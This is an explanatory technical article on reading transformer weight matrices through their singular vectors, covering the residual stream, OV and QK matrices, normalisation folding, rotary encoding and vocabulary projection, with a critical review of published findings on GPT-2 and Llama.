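# Interpreting transformer weights through singular vectors in the residual-stream basis

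## Background: the residual stream, its weight matrices and the singular value decomposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. It stores what it learns during training in its weights, which are matrices of numbers that stay fixed afterwards.

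Researchers can study a transformer's weights with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra operation that breaks a matrix into a ranked list of simple parts. Each part maps one direction in the matrix's input to one direction in its output. In a transformer, many of these directions lie in a vector space that all the layers share, so a researcher can compare them across layers or translate them into lists of tokens. The analysis is data-free, meaning that it needs the weights and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) but no runs of the model. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for avoiding such runs, which is that methods that inspect a model's activations on sample texts take a lot of computation and their conclusions may not hold for other texts. However, the weights alone show what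 a layer can do with an input but not which inputs it receives in practice.

### The residual stream and the parts that use it

At each token position, the network carries a vector $x$ of length $d_{model}$, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection, performs a computation and writes to it by adding a vector. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

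The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing. If we ignore normalisation, we can rotate the stream by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match. The model behaves exactly as before, but each coordinate now holds something different. A method that interprets individual coordinates therefore depends on the basis that training happened to produce. The SVD does not have this problem. If a matrix $W$ maps the stream to itself, the rotation turns it into $QWQ^\top$, which has the same singular values as $W$ and whose singular vectors are those of $W$ rotated by $Q$.

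Two kinds of layer use the stream. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. For a destination token $i$ and source tokens $j$, one head computes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right).$$

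The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's four weight matrices appear in the formula only as two products. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from a token and what it writes. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which pairs of tokens the head connects. Elhage and colleagues analyse the two matrices separately because either can change without changing the other.

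An MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately, computing $W_{out}\,f(W_{in}x)$, where $x$ is the stream vector at that position. The input matrix $W_{in}$ maps $x$ to hidden neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A nonlinear function $f$ acts on each neuron separately, and the output matrix $W_{out}$ maps the results back to the stream. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final stream vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary item. Vocabulary projection multiplies a single direction by $W_U$ to rank tokens by how strongly that direction promotes them.

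### The singular value decomposition

For any real matrix $W$ that acts on column vectors as $y = Wx$, the SVD is a sum of rank-one terms,

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

Here $r$ is the rank of $W$. The $v_i$ are unit vectors in the input space, all perpendicular to one another, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Applying $W$ to an input gives

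$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i.$$

To find how much of the output lies along one particular $u_k$, take the dot product of both sides with $u_k$. Every term with $i \ne k$ drops out, because $u_k \cdot u_i = 0$, and what remains is

$$u_k \cdot (Wx) = \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x).$$

Each term therefore works like a small component that measures how much of the input lies along the read direction $v_k$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and outputs the result along the write direction $u_k$. Together, $v_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $u_k$ make up one singular direction. The read directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the write directions, so no term responds to input along another's read direction or changes the output along another's write direction.

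Take a matrix with three inputs and two terms,

$$W = 5\,u_1 e_1^\top + 1\,u_2 e_2^\top,$$

where $e_1, e_2, e_3$ are the coordinate axes of the input and $u_1, u_2$ are any two perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Feed it $x = (0.1, 2, 3)$. The first term reads 0.1 and amplifies it five times, which gives $0.5\,u_1$. The second reads 2 and passes it on at gain 1. The output is $0.5\,u_1 + 2\,u_2$. The input's largest entry, the 3, has vanished, because no read direction has any component along $e_3$. And the term with five times the gain has contributed a quarter as much as the other. A singular value is a gain; it does not record how large the input along its read direction tends to be, or how often there is any.

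The same caution applies to the Eckart–Young theorem, the best-known result about the SVD. By this theorem, keeping the $k$ terms with the largest singular values gives the closest matrix of rank $k$, and the largest error on any unit input is $\sigma_{k+1}$. In the example, the closest rank-one matrix is $5\,u_1e_1^\top$. Its largest error is 1, but it misses nearly all of the output for the input above. The theorem gives every input direction equal weight, whereas real activations are very far from evenly spread across directions.

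A weight matrix can also be written as a sum of rank-one terms without the SVD. Dar and colleagues split each head into "subheads" by pairing the columns of one factor with the rows of the other, so that the OV matrix is exactly the sum of $d_{head}$ terms. These terms take little computation to obtain, but they are generally not perpendicular, and they depend on the coordinates inside the head. For any rotation $R$, replacing $W_V$ by $RW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OR^\top$ changes the subheads but leaves the product unchanged, along with its SVD and the model's behavior.

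### Which sides lie in the residual stream

A singular direction can be compared with the rest of the network only if its left or right singular vector lies in the residual stream. Here is how this applies to each matrix, assuming column vectors and the usual shapes.

| Matrix | Shape (outputs × inputs) | Largest possible rank | Sides in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input, $W_{in}$ | $d_{mlp} \times d_{model}$ | $d_{model}$ | read side only; the other side is a pattern over neurons |
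| MLP output, $W_{out}$ | $d_{model} \times d_{mlp}$ | $d_{model}$ | write side only; the other side is a pattern over neurons |
| OV, $W_O W_V$ | $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ | $d_{head}$ | read side (source token) and write side (destination token) |
| QK, $W_Q^\top W_K$ | $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ | $d_{head}$ | two read sides: query (destination token) and key (source token) |
| Unembedding, $W_U$ | $n_{vocab} \times d_{model}$ | $d_{model}$ | read side only; the other side is a pattern over tokens |

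The QK matrix is the odd one in the table, since it writes nothing. It takes two stream vectors and returns a number, and its SVD splits that number into

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

A term raises the attention score only if the destination token has a component along $u_k$ and the source token has a component of the same sign along $v_k$. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares the pair $(u_k, v_k)$ to a lock and key. Information passes between two tokens when they jointly activate a QK pair, the source token also activates a read direction of the OV matrix, and the corresponding singular values of both matrices are large.

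An attention head's OV matrix has a rank far below the dimension of the stream. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a 768-dimensional stream. An OV matrix there has 589,824 entries but at most 64 nonzero singular values, so it maps at least 704 dimensions of its input to zero. The low rank also makes it possible to compute the SVD efficiently, without forming the full matrix $W_OW_V$. One can factor $W_O = Q_1R_1$ and $W_V^\top = Q_2R_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have orthonormal columns, take the SVD of the 64 × 64 matrix $R_1R_2^\top$, and multiply its left singular vectors by $Q_1$ and its right singular vectors by $Q_2$.

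An MLP layer has no single matrix that takes the stream to the layer's output, because a nonlinearity sits between its two matrices, so researchers decompose $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that a function acting on each neuron separately breaks the rotational freedom that stream coordinates have, and encourages features (directions that each represent one concept the model uses) to line up with single neurons. Each neuron already has its own read vector, a row of $W_{in}$, and its own write vector, a column of $W_{out}$. Singular directions of an MLP matrix mix many neurons, and it's not obvious that they are better to study than the neurons' own vectors.

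### Left, right and row vectors

Many papers write vectors as rows, $y = xW$. Their weight matrices are the transposes of the ones above, and since $W^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i v_i u_i^\top$, the left and right singular vectors swap. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which decomposes the heads of the image–text model CLIP, uses rows, so the left singular vector is the read direction and the right one is the write direction. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* uses columns, so the right singular vector of $W_OW_V$ is the read direction and the left one is the write direction. Both conventions describe the same operation, and the names "read direction" and "write direction" apply in either.

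QK matrices are the exception. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses column vectors and defines the matrix as $W_Q^\top W_K$. *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) define it as $W_QW_K^\top$. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are themselves transposed between the two conventions, so both formulas give the same matrix. In all three papers, the left singular vectors belong to the query and the right ones to the key.

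Confusing the read and write directions of an MLP matrix usually causes an obvious error, because a vector of length $d_{mlp}$ does not fit into the residual stream. Both directions of an OV matrix have length $d_{model}$, so the same mistake causes no shape mismatch. The safe check is to run the supposed read direction through the head's own code and see whether the output is $\sigma$ times the write direction.

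### Layer normalisation

So far the layers have read $x$ directly. In practice most models normalise the stream before each read. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. Subtracting the mean is itself a linear map, $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which deletes the component along the all-ones vector. With $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of scales, a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ computes

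$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{s(x)}\,(W\Gamma C)\,x + (W\beta + b).$$

Everything except $1/s(x)$ is fixed, so one can fold the fixed factors into the weights and decompose $W\Gamma C$ instead of $W$. Ferrando and colleagues derive the same identity in row form. Many recent models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that skips the centring, so the matrix to decompose for them is $W\Gamma$.

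Skipping the folding changes the singular value decomposition. If the running example has a scale of $\gamma = (0.1, 1, 1)$ and we leave out the centring, the folded matrix is $0.5\,u_1e_1^\top + 1\,u_2e_2^\top$, so the two directions swap order. The read directions themselves stay the same in this example because they lie along coordinate axes, but in general they change too. For instance, a matrix with the single row $(1, 1)$ has the read direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and folding in $\gamma = (3,1)$ turns it by about 27 degrees, to $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$. Dar and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, arguing that it changes only the magnitude of a vector and not its direction. That is true of the division by $s(x)$, but the learned scales and the centring can change the direction.

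Folding also puts all directions into the same coordinates. Layers write to the raw stream but read from its normalised version, so a read direction isn't strictly comparable with a write direction from an earlier layer until it has been folded. In models that normalise before each layer, only the sides that read from the stream need folding. These are the read sides of the MLP input and OV matrices, both sides of the QK matrix, and the read side of the unembedding, into which the final normalisation is folded.

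The remaining factor, $1/s(x)$, scales all of a layer's inputs equally for a given token, so it does not change the relative contributions of the layer's read directions. However, it varies between tokens and between layers, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different sets of layers.

### Biases

A bias is a vector that a layer adds whatever its input, and a plain SVD of $W$ ignores it. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, include it by prepending a constant 1 to every input and attaching the bias to the matrix, an idea already in Elhage and colleagues. In column form, with $b$ as an extra first column,

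$$\begin{pmatrix} b & W \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ x \end{pmatrix} = Wx + b.$$

Ahmad and colleagues build such an augmented matrix for all four maps of GPT-2 small (QK, OV, MLP input and MLP output), then learn a mask over the resulting directions. They report that the QK matrices stay at rank 64 while the OV matrices rise to 65. Query and key biases add no rank because they act inside the head's 64 dimensions. The attention layer's output bias, split equally among the heads, is added directly to the residual stream and generally points outside the 64 dimensions that a head can write to, so it adds one to the rank.

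The construction is exact, but it shifts the directions. Suppose the running example has a bias of $10\,u_2$. Writing $e_0$ for the constant input, the augmented matrix is

$$5\,u_1e_1^\top + u_2\,(10\,e_0 + e_2)^\top.$$

Its top singular value is now $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, and the matching read direction is 99.5 per cent constant input, with a small component along $e_2$. The direction that ranked second now ranks first, mostly because of the constant input. If we then drop the constant coordinate to return to the residual stream, the read directions no longer have unit length and, in general, are no longer orthogonal.

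With QK matrices there is a further oddity. The expanded score is

$$(W_Qx_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_Kx_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + b_Q^\top b_K.$$

The second and fourth terms do not contain the source token $x_j$, so they add the same amount to every score that the softmax compares, and the softmax cancels them. They still contribute to the singular values and vectors of the full augmented matrix. To study what a head attends to, it may be cleaner to decompose $W_Q^\top W_K$ alone and keep $b_Q^\top W_K$ as a separate preference for certain source tokens. The question is becoming less important, since Llama, PaLM and OLMo have no biases in their attention matrices.

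### Gated MLPs

The formula $W_{out}f(W_{in}x)$ describes older models such as GPT-2. Many newer ones, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP with three matrices:

$$y = W_{out}\big(f(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x)\big) = W_{out}\,D(x)\,W_{up}\,x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $D(x)$ is the diagonal matrix with $f(W_{gate}x)$ on its diagonal. Two matrices now read from the stream, and one of them sets the gain on each neuron of the other. The effective map from stream to stream is $W_{out}D(x)W_{up}$, and it is a different matrix for each input.

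The top singular direction of the effective map can change from token to token, even with only two neurons. Let $W_{up}$ and $W_{out}$ both be the identity. If a token sets the gates to $(1, 0.1)$, the top singular direction is the first axis, but if another token sets them to $(0.1, 1)$, the top direction is the second axis. Decomposing the fixed product $W_{out}W_{up}$ instead treats every gate as equal to 1.

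Without data, we can still compute the SVD of each matrix separately. The read directions of $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ show what the layer is sensitive to, and the write directions of $W_{out}$ show what it can add to the residual stream. Which reads lead to which writes depends on the gate values, and finding those requires running the model.

### Rotary position encoding

The QK matrix has a complication of its own in models with rotary position encoding, again including the Llama family. This scheme puts no position information into the stream. It rotates each head's query and key vectors by an amount that depends on where their tokens stand. *Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the standard definition: the encoding groups a vector's $d$ coordinates into pairs and turns pair $i$ at position $t$ through an angle $t\theta_i$, with $\theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$. If $R_t$ stands for the whole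 rotation, the score between a query at position $s$ and a key at position $t$ is

$$(R_sW_Qx_s)^\top(R_tW_Kx_t) = x_s^\top\,\big(W_Q^\top R_{t-s}W_K\big)\,x_t.$$

*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) writes the interaction in this form, with a separate effective matrix for each relative position. The plain $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself.

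How misleading the plain QK matrix is depends on how fast each pair of coordinates rotates. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. A query and a key that both point along its first coordinate score $+1$ at distance zero but $\cos 3 \approx -0.99$ three tokens apart, so a match becomes a mismatch. The slowest pair of a 64-dimensional head turns by less than 8 degrees over a thousand tokens. The plain QK matrix therefore describes the head's matching reasonably well for slow pairs but poorly for fast ones.

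Sanyal and colleagues point out that the rotation acts inside the head, after the projections. At every distance, then, query-side read directions stay within the subspace that $W_Q$ reads, key-side ones stay within the subspace that $W_K$ reads, and the rank never exceeds $d_{head}$. The pairing of query directions with key directions changes with distance, as do the singular values. A direction along which all tokens have nearly the same value would normally add a constant that the softmax cancels, but under rotation it creates a bias towards certain distances.

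On this basis, Sanyal and colleagues use the plain SVD as a stand-in for Llama-2-7B and test it by truncation. They rebuilt the query and key weights of layers 8 to 11 using only the directions marked as important by a score that combines singular values with measured activations. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 5.58 on the WikiText-2 corpus. Truncating layers 4 to 7 in the same way raised perplexity to 8.11; the score had not marked these layers as redundant. They argue that if the stand-in failed under rotation, truncation would have damaged both groups of layers.

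I find, on the formulas alone, a weaker case than that.

The rebuilt weights express queries and keys in SVD coordinates, which mix the coordinate pairs that the model normally rotates. The model then applies its usual rotation to these new coordinates. As written, this changes the attention scores at every distance except zero, even if no direction is dropped. The small loss in layers 8 to 11 may mostly mean that those layers tolerate distorted attention.

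Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The attention score is then the sum of a rotated part and an unrotated part, and the unrotated part has one fixed matrix that the SVD describes exactly. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines one such head, which has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates and helps match closing brackets to their openers. The head's strongest attention fell on the matching opener in 17.57 per cent of cases, compared with 15.27 per cent using only the unrotated coordinates and 0.041 per cent using only the rotated ones. For this head, an SVD that ignored the rotated block would keep most of the content matching, but one head on one synthetic task doesn't establish how common that is.

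In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Each query head still needs its own QK matrix, but the key sides of all the QK matrices in a group lie in the same small subspace. Sanyal and colleagues leave two extensions of their method to future work, one that handles this grouping and one that respects the rotary pairs. The rotation acts only on queries and keys, so only the grouping affects OV matrices. Heads in a group share value weights, so the read directions of their OV matrices also lie in one small subspace.

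### The sign of a direction

Even once the matrix is chosen, its SVD does not fix the signs of the singular vectors. Since $\sigma(-u)(-v)^\top = \sigma uv^\top$, flipping both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. In the running example, the first term may read $e_1$ and write $u_1$, or read $-e_1$ and write $-u_1$. In the second case it reads $-0.1$ and writes $-0.5$ times $-u_1$, which is the same $0.5\,u_1$. Software returns one version or the other for reasons unrelated to the model. Flipping only one of the two vectors would change the matrix, so the matrix does determine which end of the read direction goes with which end of the write direction.

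Both ends of a singular direction can carry meaning. Ahmad and colleagues describe the seventh singular direction of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, on which names such as "Mary" average $+3.52$ and action words such as "went" average $-4.44$. These signs are arbitrary, because an equally valid SVD would put the names at the negative end. The positive sign is therefore no reason to call this a "name direction", and a researcher who looked only at the positive end would miss the action words. In a QK matrix, each end gives a separate match, because two negative components multiply to raise the score just as two positive ones do.

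Flipping the signs of a read vector and its write vector together gives another valid SVD, so comparisons of singular directions between layers or models use the absolute value of the cosine, or flip both vectors together before comparing. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two read directions within their plane, with the same rotation of the write directions, also gives a valid SVD.

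## Naming a direction by the tokens it promotes

A singular direction in the residual stream is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which people can't interpret directly. Vocabulary projection turns it into a ranked list of tokens. If the top tokens have something in common, a researcher can name the direction after it. For example, a direction whose list starts with "dogs", "puppies" and "veterinarian" could be called an animal direction.

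### From the logit lens to weight vectors

The idea comes from the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding matrix only to the residual stream after the last layer. The logit lens applies them after an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

The same multiplication works on a piece of the stream. Suppose a layer adds $a\,u$, where $u$ is a write direction and $a$ is its coefficient for the current token, and no later layer reacts to it. If we treat the final normaliser $s$ as fixed and fold in the final scales and centring, the logits change by

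$$\Delta \ell = \frac{a}{s}\,W_U\,\Gamma C\,u.$$

The order of the tokens depends only on $u$. The input determines only $a$, which sets how far the logits move and, if negative, lowers the top tokens' logits instead of raising them. For a write direction, the list therefore describes the direct effect on the prediction exactly. It leaves out the effect of later layers that read $u$, which may be most of the total effect when $u$ is written by an early layer.

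Geva and colleagues projected the write vectors of MLP neurons onto the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues later extended the method to all of a model's weights, working mostly with GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters, 24 layers, 16 heads per layer). For each attention head they scored every pair of vocabulary items by $w_j^\top W_{OV}\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of the input token and $w_j$ is the unembedding row of the output token, and read the 50 highest-scoring pairs. Head 9 of layer 20 pairs prepositions with words that often follow them ("on" with "behalf", "under" with "regime"). Head 13 of layer 19 pairs the first letter of a word with its last piece, such as "G" with "vernment". They picked these heads by hand from 384, so the examples show that some heads are readable but not how many.

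In about 5 per cent of MLP neurons, the read vector and the write vector share at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. The published examples come from that 5 per cent.

A comparison between models gives better evidence that projecting weights onto the vocabulary is a sensible way to read them. Dar and colleagues took two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds, projected their weight vectors onto the vocabulary, and matched layers across the two models by how strongly the projections correlated. Layers tended to match those at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection, the matching looked random, as expected, since nothing ties the coordinates of one model's residual stream to those of the other's.

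### Projecting singular vectors instead of neurons

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, working at the AI company Conjecture, tried the method on individual neurons and found that most of them give mixed lists. They considered the published examples cherry-picked, and replaced neurons with singular vectors. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take an MLP input matrix, an MLP output matrix or the OV matrix of one head.
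2. Compute the SVD and keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. For OV matrices, where both sides do, they used the write directions.
3. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every vocabulary item.
4. Sort the items and look for a theme among the top ones, then do the same with the vector's sign flipped.

They had two reasons to expect singular vectors to be interpretable. If a model stores concepts as directions spread over many neurons, single neurons are the wrong unit to study. The leading singular vectors are also the directions that the matrix amplifies most. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because a matrix can amplify a direction that the model doesn't use. Neither reason implies that the model's concepts should be perpendicular to each other, as singular vectors must be. Their main argument was that the token lists looked much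 better than those for neurons. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, they judged 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 singular vectors highly interpretable, but they only browsed the neurons' lists and made no matching count.

The attention heads gave the most striking lists. In head 10 of layer 22, one singular vector covers writing, two cover recordings, two cover journals and newspapers, and the seventh covers social media, especially Twitter. Head 8 of the same layer covers places, except for one direction for computer operating systems. Millidge and Black often found that a head has a broad subject and each singular vector covers part of it. Head 3 of that layer instead has clear but unrelated directions for cold, rain, dogs, and killing and the undead. Head 2 is mostly unreadable. MLP matrices are far larger than heads and mix many subjects in one layer. Their singular vectors stay readable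 further down the ranking, though few are readable past the hundredth.

### Frequency, opposite signs and QK matrices

The top singular vector of a matrix usually has the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other, rather than tokens that share a topic. Brown saw something similar in VGG-16, an image-recognition network. Its top direction was systematically harder to interpret than the rest and tended to respond to fur or hair texture, which many image classes share.

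Rare tokens may turn up so often because their embeddings are long. In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) sorted the token embeddings of the smallest GPT-2 by length. Rare strings such as "soDeliveryDate" have the longest vectors, and words like "for", "in" and "at" have the shortest. A projection score is a dot product, so a long embedding can reach the top of a list without being closely aligned with the direction. In 11 of the 12 heads in that model's last layer, the top write direction lists strings like "DragonMagazine" and "cloneembedreportprint". Once Molina added the scale and bias of the final normalisation, the tokens that the model favours regardless of input were "the", "and", "a", "in" and the comma. Leaving out the final normalisation therefore changes which tokens rank highest.

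Further down the ranking, the two ends of a singular vector usually represent different parts of one subject, such as hearing and listening. Sometimes they represent opposites. In head 3 of layer 22, fire is at one end of a direction and ice is at the other. Millidge and Black suggest that this costs the model little, because a text about one is rarely about the other, so the direction seldom has to represent both at once. They did not test whether fire and ice are also opposite each other in the activations.

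The method did much worse on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that this is because these matrices often match tokens by grammar or position rather than topic. An induction head, for instance, attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, regardless of what that token is. There is no reason to expect a direction used for this kind of matching to produce a list of related words.

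The failure is partial, however. In head 0 of layer 0 in the smallest GPT-2, Molina found a QK direction that connects "self", "class" and "import" with "Python". In the last layer, the query sides shared themes such as punctuation or gender with the OV matrices of the same heads, while the key sides showed none. Molina also passed the embeddings of common nouns through whole QK matrices. In layer 0, three heads returned the input noun itself, and others returned words that often come before it, such as "space" and "lunch" for "time". This test makes it easy to recognise a head that attends to repeated words, but the head's singular vectors need not have topics, since it treats every word alike.

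### Counting the readable directions

Selected heads cannot show how common readable directions are, so Millidge and Black hand-labelled the first 40 read directions of every MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium. Labelling all 960 directions took about six hours. They called a direction interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists with two clear themes and usually rejected vague ones.

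The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with layer depth. Within the ranking by singular value, the middle directions were the most interpretable. The first direction usually reflected token frequency, and the later ones were harder to interpret.

To cover more models, they used GPT-3, a larger language model. They showed it the top tokens of a direction and asked it to name a common theme or say there was none. In a separate prompt, they asked it to check the proposed answer. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps. They ran this on the top 30 directions of each MLP input and output matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, about 4,300 directions in all. The interpretable share rose from about 40 to 50 per cent in early layers to about 80 to 90 per cent in late ones. The results were very noisy, and the share fell slightly at the very end.

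These percentages are probably too high. Millidge and Black report that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. They used mostly negative examples in its prompt to counter this, and the checking step removed some of the invented themes but also some good answers. The results changed with the number and choice of examples, and a single example about fire could make GPT-3 label unrelated lists as being about fire. The researchers also had no correct answers to score the labels against, and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own.

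The hand labels and the automatic ones also disagree about how interpretability varies with rank. GPT-3 labelled 70 to 80 per cent of directions as interpretable at every rank up to 30, with no inverted U. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. An example in GPT-3's prompt may explain part of it. The example lists very common words and punctuation marks, including "the", "and" and a comma, and gives a sample answer saying that most of them are prepositions. This led GPT-3 to accept the kind of frequency list that the human labellers rejected.

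As a control, they applied the same procedure to matrices of random numbers and saw no themes, so the themes come from training. But a trained matrix differs from a random one in more than its singular vectors, so the control doesn't show whether the singular vectors themselves matter. Each head in GPT-2 medium writes to a 64-dimensional subspace. If that whole subspace relates to places, many directions in it might give lists of places, not just the singular vectors. Rotating the singular vectors at random within the subspace and labelling the resulting directions would test this. It would also help to know how often GPT-3 finds a theme in lists from random matrices.

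Readable singular vectors show that a weight matrix has encoded which words occur together. The model could well use that information, but a list of related words is not evidence that it does. Latent semantic analysis, a much older technique from information retrieval, also produces such lists. It builds a table of how often each word occurs in each document, reduces the weight of very common words and takes the SVD. The resulting dimensions read like topics, at least after a further rotation, although a table of word counts does not process meaning. Millidge and Black provided somewhat stronger evidence that a model uses these directions by deleting single directions and finding that the matching word became less likely.

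A high-ranking token may even be a mistake. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, examines the direct path from the token "IN" through the residual stream to the logits. The largest weight on that path promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only increase the model's error. The note attributes this weight to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that this path mainly predicts "utions".

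### Searching for a direction by its words

Vocabulary projection can also run backwards, from words to directions. Dar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a few related tokens, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranked MLP neurons by their dot product with the average. Millidge and Black did the same with singular vectors. They turned a set of query words into a vector $\hat{x}$ in the residual stream and listed the singular vectors $v_i$ with

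$$|\cos(\hat{x}, v_i)| > 0.15.$$

A query about fire found the fire direction, and also directions for ice and rain, whose cosines with the query were strongly negative.

The threshold of 0.15 is low but not unreasonable. Two random vectors in the 1,024-dimensional stream of GPT-2 medium typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so 0.15 would be rare even among the roughly 74,000 singular vectors of the model's MLP and OV matrices. But real embeddings are not random. They share a common component, which can raise their cosine with a direction regardless of the query. Dar and colleagues subtracted the average embedding before searching and got more interpretable results.

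The search also shows that a token list can identify a direction well enough to find it again and still describe it poorly. When Millidge and Black used the top tokens of a singular vector as the query, the resulting vector had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original, so the tokens recovered about a quarter of its squared length. They did not know why the loss was so large, but found that query vectors built from the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix worked much better than those built from the ordinary embeddings.

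### Projecting a read direction

Millidge and Black multiplied the read directions of MLP input matrices by the unembedding matrix, as they did with write directions. A read direction measures the stream and does not promote any tokens, so the formula for $\Delta\ell$ does not apply to it, and the resulting list of tokens needs a different justification.

We might ask how a read direction $v$ depends on the tokens that the logit lens would show. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits are $\ell = W_Ux$. Since $W_U$ has many more rows than columns, and assuming its columns are independent, we can recover $x$ from $\ell$ and write

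$$v\cdot x = \big(W_U\,(W_U^\top W_U)^{-1}v\big)\cdot \ell.$$

The vector in brackets is the pseudo-inverse projection of $v$. Its entries weight the token logits so that their weighted sum equals the dot product of the residual stream with $v$. Ordinary vocabulary projection uses $W_Uv$ instead. The two projections rank tokens identically if $W_U^\top W_U$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the unembedding vectors are spread evenly over all directions.

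Ordinary projection and the pseudo-inverse can rank tokens differently, even with a vocabulary of three. Let the token vectors be $A = (3,1)$, $B = (3,-1)$ and $C = (5,0)$, and let $v = (1,1)$. Ordinary projection gives scores of 4, 2 and 5, so $C$ comes first. The pseudo-inverse gives 0.57, −0.43 and 0.12, so $A$ comes first and $B$'s score is negative. Both lists are correct. The first ranks tokens by how strongly $v$ would respond to a stream that held only that token's vector, while the second gives the weights for computing $v$'s response from the logits.

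Dar and colleagues favor ordinary projection because they view a weight vector on the read side as a detector. They argue that if earlier layers have filled the stream with vectors that each represent a group of related tokens, trying the detector on every token's embedding will show what it responds to. They also tested how well each projection works when only its largest entries are kept. For pairs of random vectors, they compared the true dot product with the one computed from the 1,000 largest entries of each projection. Ordinary projection scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. With longer lists, ordinary projection became a worse approximation, and in GPT-2 large the pseudo-inverse was better at most lengths. The test supports ordinary projection as a convenience for short lists, but it does not establish that the listed tokens are what activates the component in real text.

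The detector argument uses the input embeddings, and the logit argument uses the unembedding matrix. These are the same matrix in GPT-2 but separate matrices in Llama 2, so Llama 2 requires a choice between them. For a read direction in an early layer, the input embeddings are the natural choice because the stream still consists largely of them. In a late layer, the stream is closer to a prediction, so the unembedding matrix seems more suitable.

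Molina projected both sides of the OV matrices in layers 0, 5 and 11 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. For the read sides, Molina first passed the token embeddings through the layer's own normalisation parameters, which solves the folding problem. Layer 0 had no readable heads, layer 5 had one (on politics and chemistry), and layer 11 had nine out of 12. These are one person's judgements about whole heads, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages for MLP matrices. They do suggest that the readable heads in layers 19 and 22 of GPT-2 medium are typical only of a model's late layers.

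Four of the pairs that Molina lists for layer 11 show what the second side adds:

| Head | Top tokens of the read direction | Top tokens of the write direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dairy, farm, Veget | USDA, Dairy, cows |
| 3 | instrument, musical, guitar | Billboard, halftime, Grammy |
| 4 | aughter, gling, eland | L, l, L |
| 4 | redits, rossover, ameron | F, K, k |

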